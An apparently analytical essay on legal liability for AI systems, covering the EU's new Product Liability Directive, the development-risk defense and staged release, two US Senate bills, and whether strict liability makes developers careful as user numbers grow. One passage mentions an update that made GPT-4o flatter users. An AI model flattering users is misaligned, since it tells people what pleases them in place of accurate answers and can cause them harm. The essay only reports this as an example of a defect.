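EU countries are due to apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Bystanders as well as users can claim, and a company can't escape liability through its terms of service. A warning can still matter, because a court considers how a company presented its product when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect.

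The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It leaves out purely financial losses, damaged reputations and discrimination, so it would have helped neither the Munich publishers nor a job applicant whom a chatbot ranked too low. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but has since withdrawn it (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*).

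Even a dangerous answer about medicines may fall outside the new rules, because information is not a product under the directive. The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is the same kind of mistake. The injured person could reply that a newspaper only carries its writer's advice, while the chatbot produced the dose itself, so the fault lies in how the product works. Courts have yet to decide, but the injured person's argument seems stronger to me only where the software calculates an answer for a particular person.

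The old rules protected a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Software developers will lose that defense while they still control the product, if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users caused someone a recognized psychological injury, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe.

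### Releasing a system to discover its faults

The directive keeps another defense relevant to early release. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, either when the product came onto the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. Individual countries may restrict this defense.

A developer that releases a system to find its faults seems well placed to defend itself in court with OpenAI's argument that some faults appear only in use.

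But the test is objective: it depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the developer knew, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding looking for faults. Because language models are widely known to invent facts, a developer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered this tendency, though it might claim that nobody could have predicted a particular false answer.

A developer would need about three million graded answers to be fairly sure of finding a fault that appears once in a million answers. Grading that many is expensive but requires no new science, so a court could decide that the fault was discoverable. A developer that went straight from a thousand testers to a billion users would struggle to argue that nobody could have found the fault first, because a release to a million people probably would have revealed it. A developer that expanded in steps, and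 paid experts to grade answers at each one, would have a better case. The defense could therefore reward staged release, although the directive doesn't mention it.

The defense should also get weaker once the first victims have reported the fault, because the developer then knows about the defect and still controls the system. People harmed after that would have a stronger claim than the people whose injuries revealed it. This is uncomfortable, because the first victims did the most to make the system safer for everyone else.

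### American bills

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and where they fail.

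Under the RISE Act, a client whose attorney cited invented cases could still sue the attorney but usually not the developer. That makes sense for errors the attorney could easily have caught, but less sense for a rare fault that only the developer could have found. Neither bill ties liability to the number of users.

### Whether liability makes developers more careful with larger audiences

If a developer has to pay for all the harm its errors cause, it owes more as it gains users, so it has a reason to be more careful before each expansion. A regulator doesn't need to choose the threshold. These payments would also meet Endörfer's condition that victims of foreseeable harm be compensated.

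Only strict liability gives a developer full reason to consider how many people use a system that still makes errors. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule gives people a reason to take care but not to limit how much of a risky activity they do. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable precautions pays no damages, however many users it has.

Suppose a developer earns $1 in advertising from each new user, and each new user's questions cause $2 of expected harm to bystanders. If users gain only 50 cents each, the expansion does more harm than good. A careful developer would still go ahead under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability. Now suppose users gain $5 each. The expansion is worthwhile, but under strict liability the developer would still lose $1 per user, because it can't collect the benefit that its users receive for free.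 The objection that liability deters useful releases is therefore serious for chatbots, since only about one in 12 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it.

The opposite objection is that developers will rarely have to pay. If an error costs a million people $5 each, the total is $5 million, but almost nobody will sue over $5. If one victim in 1,000 makes a successful claim, the developer pays $5,000 and has little reason to spend $100,000 on a correction. Victims of discrimination often can't tell that an error occurred, and *Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it is for them to prove an error they suspect.

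Small claims sometimes succeed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt C$812 because Air Canada's chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Medsker and Virmani point out that Moffatt had a single, clear loss, an obvious cause and a suitable tribunal, and that these conditions rarely occur together. The money also had to come from the airline, which deployed the chatbot, rather than from the company that built the model.

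Group claims can help people who received the same wrong answer share the cost of proving it was wrong. They help less when each person gets a slightly different answer. Liability may also do less to deter very large losses. If a small company's chatbot reaches millions of people and causes $500 million of harm, the company will go bankrupt long before it has paid in full, so the threat of paying the last $400 million may not affect its decisions. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the shortfall, though errors that affect many users at once, like floods, are difficult to insure.

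These objections apply to different errors, so one rule need not cover them all. Strict liability is easiest to defend for grave injuries to bystanders, who gain nothing from the system and can't protect themselves by reading a warning. For small losses, a regulator could charge the developer according to the number of answers its system gives and the error rate experts find in a random sample of them. The charge would rise with the number of users even if nobody sued. For discriminatory errors, the regulator would need a separate sample for each group.
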